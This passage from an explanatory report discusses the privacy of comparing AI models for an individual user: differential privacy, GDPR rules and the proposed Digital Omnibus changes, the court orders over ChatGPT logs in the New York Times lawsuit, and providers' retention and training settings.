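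Ruth can still benefit from other people's data. Partial pooling needs the average difference between the two models across users, which a provider could publish with noise added. If 10,000 users each contribute one difference between −100 and +100 points, changing one person's data moves the average by at most 0.02 points, so the noise can be tiny. The provider could publish the spread between users in a similar way. Ruth's phone could then combine these figures with her private result to calculate the pooled estimate.

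If the phone computes the result, the provider also doesn't have to keep a score for each user. But if both models run in the provider's data centre, the provider still receives every message. It may also learn the result, since it can easily infer that B won if the phone starts sending everything to B.

The provider can also compute a private result on its own servers, but it then holds a linked history and a conclusion about the user. Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals to others. Whether the provider may build that history is a legal question.

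### What European law already requires

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about identifiable people. This includes a chat log tied to an account and a score that records which model suits the account's owner.

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways. The GDPR makes reuse for statistics easier, which helps a provider that wants to compare average satisfaction with two models. But its recitals, which explain the rules, describe statistics as results that are not used to support decisions about a particular person. Choosing a model for Ruth is such a decision, so the provider would need to justify the reuse in another way. The provider's safest option would be to name the purpose when it collects the data, for example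 "to find out which model works best for you". The GDPR also limits collection to what the purpose requires, so tracking users' eyes as well as reading their ratings would be hard to justify.

The provider also needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest. Consent means the user agrees freely to a specific use and can withdraw at any time. The provider can rely on legitimate interest without asking first, but the processing must be necessary for a genuine interest, and the user's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Estimating how well the model serves the user could benefit them directly, which strengthens the provider's case for legitimate interest. The case would be weaker if the provider used the same history to work out how to keep the user chatting.

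Estimating fit is probably profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences or performance at work. Profiling is legal, but people can object to it when it relies on legitimate interest. Stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Switching someone between two writing assistants would rarely have such effects, but the same estimate could seriously affect employees if their employer used it to judge them.

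Processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, requires more than a legitimate interest, usually explicit consent. An assistant's logs contain a lot of such data. For the user who asked for help with an email, a spreadsheet and a rash, a provider might be able to compare models on the email and the spreadsheet without explicit consent, but not on the rash. The comparison would then leave out the task where a bad answer could do the most harm.

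Users can also ask for a copy of their personal data, including conclusions the provider has drawn about them, and in many cases have it erased. With a copy, they can check the provider's estimate of how well a model serves them, or use their history to make their own. Erasing data protects the user but can bias the estimate. For example, if someone deletes embarrassing chats in which model A gave bad advice, A will look better in the chats that remain.

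### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. None is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February. The institutions will then negotiate a final text.

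According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's text would add an Article 88bis stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many companies already rely on this basis for training, but whether this is legal is disputed. Because the article also covers operating AI, a provider could probably cite it when comparing models for one user. People would keep the right to object.

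Commentators disagree about how much this would change. KIberblick says that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of legitimate interest. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, argues that the text would in effect assume that the company's interest wins, and that the safeguards the text mentions already apply to any processing. If noyb is right, a provider could build a detailed profile from years of chats without asking the user, whose main protection would be to find out and object.

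A narrow exception would allow sensitive data to remain in training data only if it was there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. The exception would help a company that trains a model on a huge collection of text, but would be little help to one that deliberately analyses a user's questions about their health.

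White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and added rules on pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. KIberblick explains that coded data would not count as personal for an outside recipient who cannot identify the people in it. That could let independent researchers study linked histories, which they can rarely do now. But long histories tend to identify people even without names. Ruth's emails, for example, mention her building, her tenants and the day the water will be off.

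The text could still change considerably. As recently as April 2026, member states opposed adding the legitimate-interest article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council also wants to let companies refuse unfounded or excessive access requests more easily, which could make it harder for users to check what a provider has concluded about them.

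### ChatGPT logs in court

Despite its own privacy rules, a provider may not control who reads its logs. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered chats that users had deleted. It applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

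OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, mostly news sites. The company said only a small legal and security team could access the stored data, and that it could use the data only to meet legal obligations. Retention took away users' control over their deleted chats and did not improve any measure of how well ChatGPT served them.

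In a separate dispute, the New York Times first demanded that OpenAI hand over 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million anonymized logs, and found that it had not explained how this would endanger users' privacy given the court's protective order. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

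OpenAI complied after removing or masking identifying details, and restricts how the publishers can copy and print the logs. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November both sides were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

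The sample probably contains very little about most individuals. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If the total were 20 billion, the sample would include one conversation in 1,000. If the sample were also random, someone with 500 conversations would have a 61% chance of not appearing and a 9% chance of appearing more than once. A file built to measure how well a model serves one user would reveal more, because it would keep all 500 conversations together. The orders give providers a reason to avoid building such files or to keep them on users' own devices.

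### Retention and training settings

How much history a provider holds also depends on its settings and on what users delete. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said that people on consumer plans could opt out of having their chats used to improve its models, and that it did not train on business customers' data by default. It removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them. Some business customers could arrange for it to store no prompts or answers.

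Other providers' terms differed, and any provider's terms can change. When Tamkin and colleagues described Clio in 2024, Anthropic did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default. In August 2025 it began asking consumers whether it could, with permission switched on by default, and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. In 2025, Google's Gemini app deleted activity after 18 months by default but kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with Meta AI to personalize ads and other content in many countries. A history collected for advertising could also help measure how well a model serves a user, but the user might reasonably accept one use and refuse the other.

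Deleting chats limits what a provider can learn. Someone who has ten conversations a day and deletes each one would leave OpenAI with at most about 300 under the 30-day rule. If each of two models had handled half of them, 300 conversations would be enough to detect a rise in satisfaction from 70% to 84%, but not to 80%. A user who wants a more precise answer has to let someone keep the history for longer or save a copy themselves.
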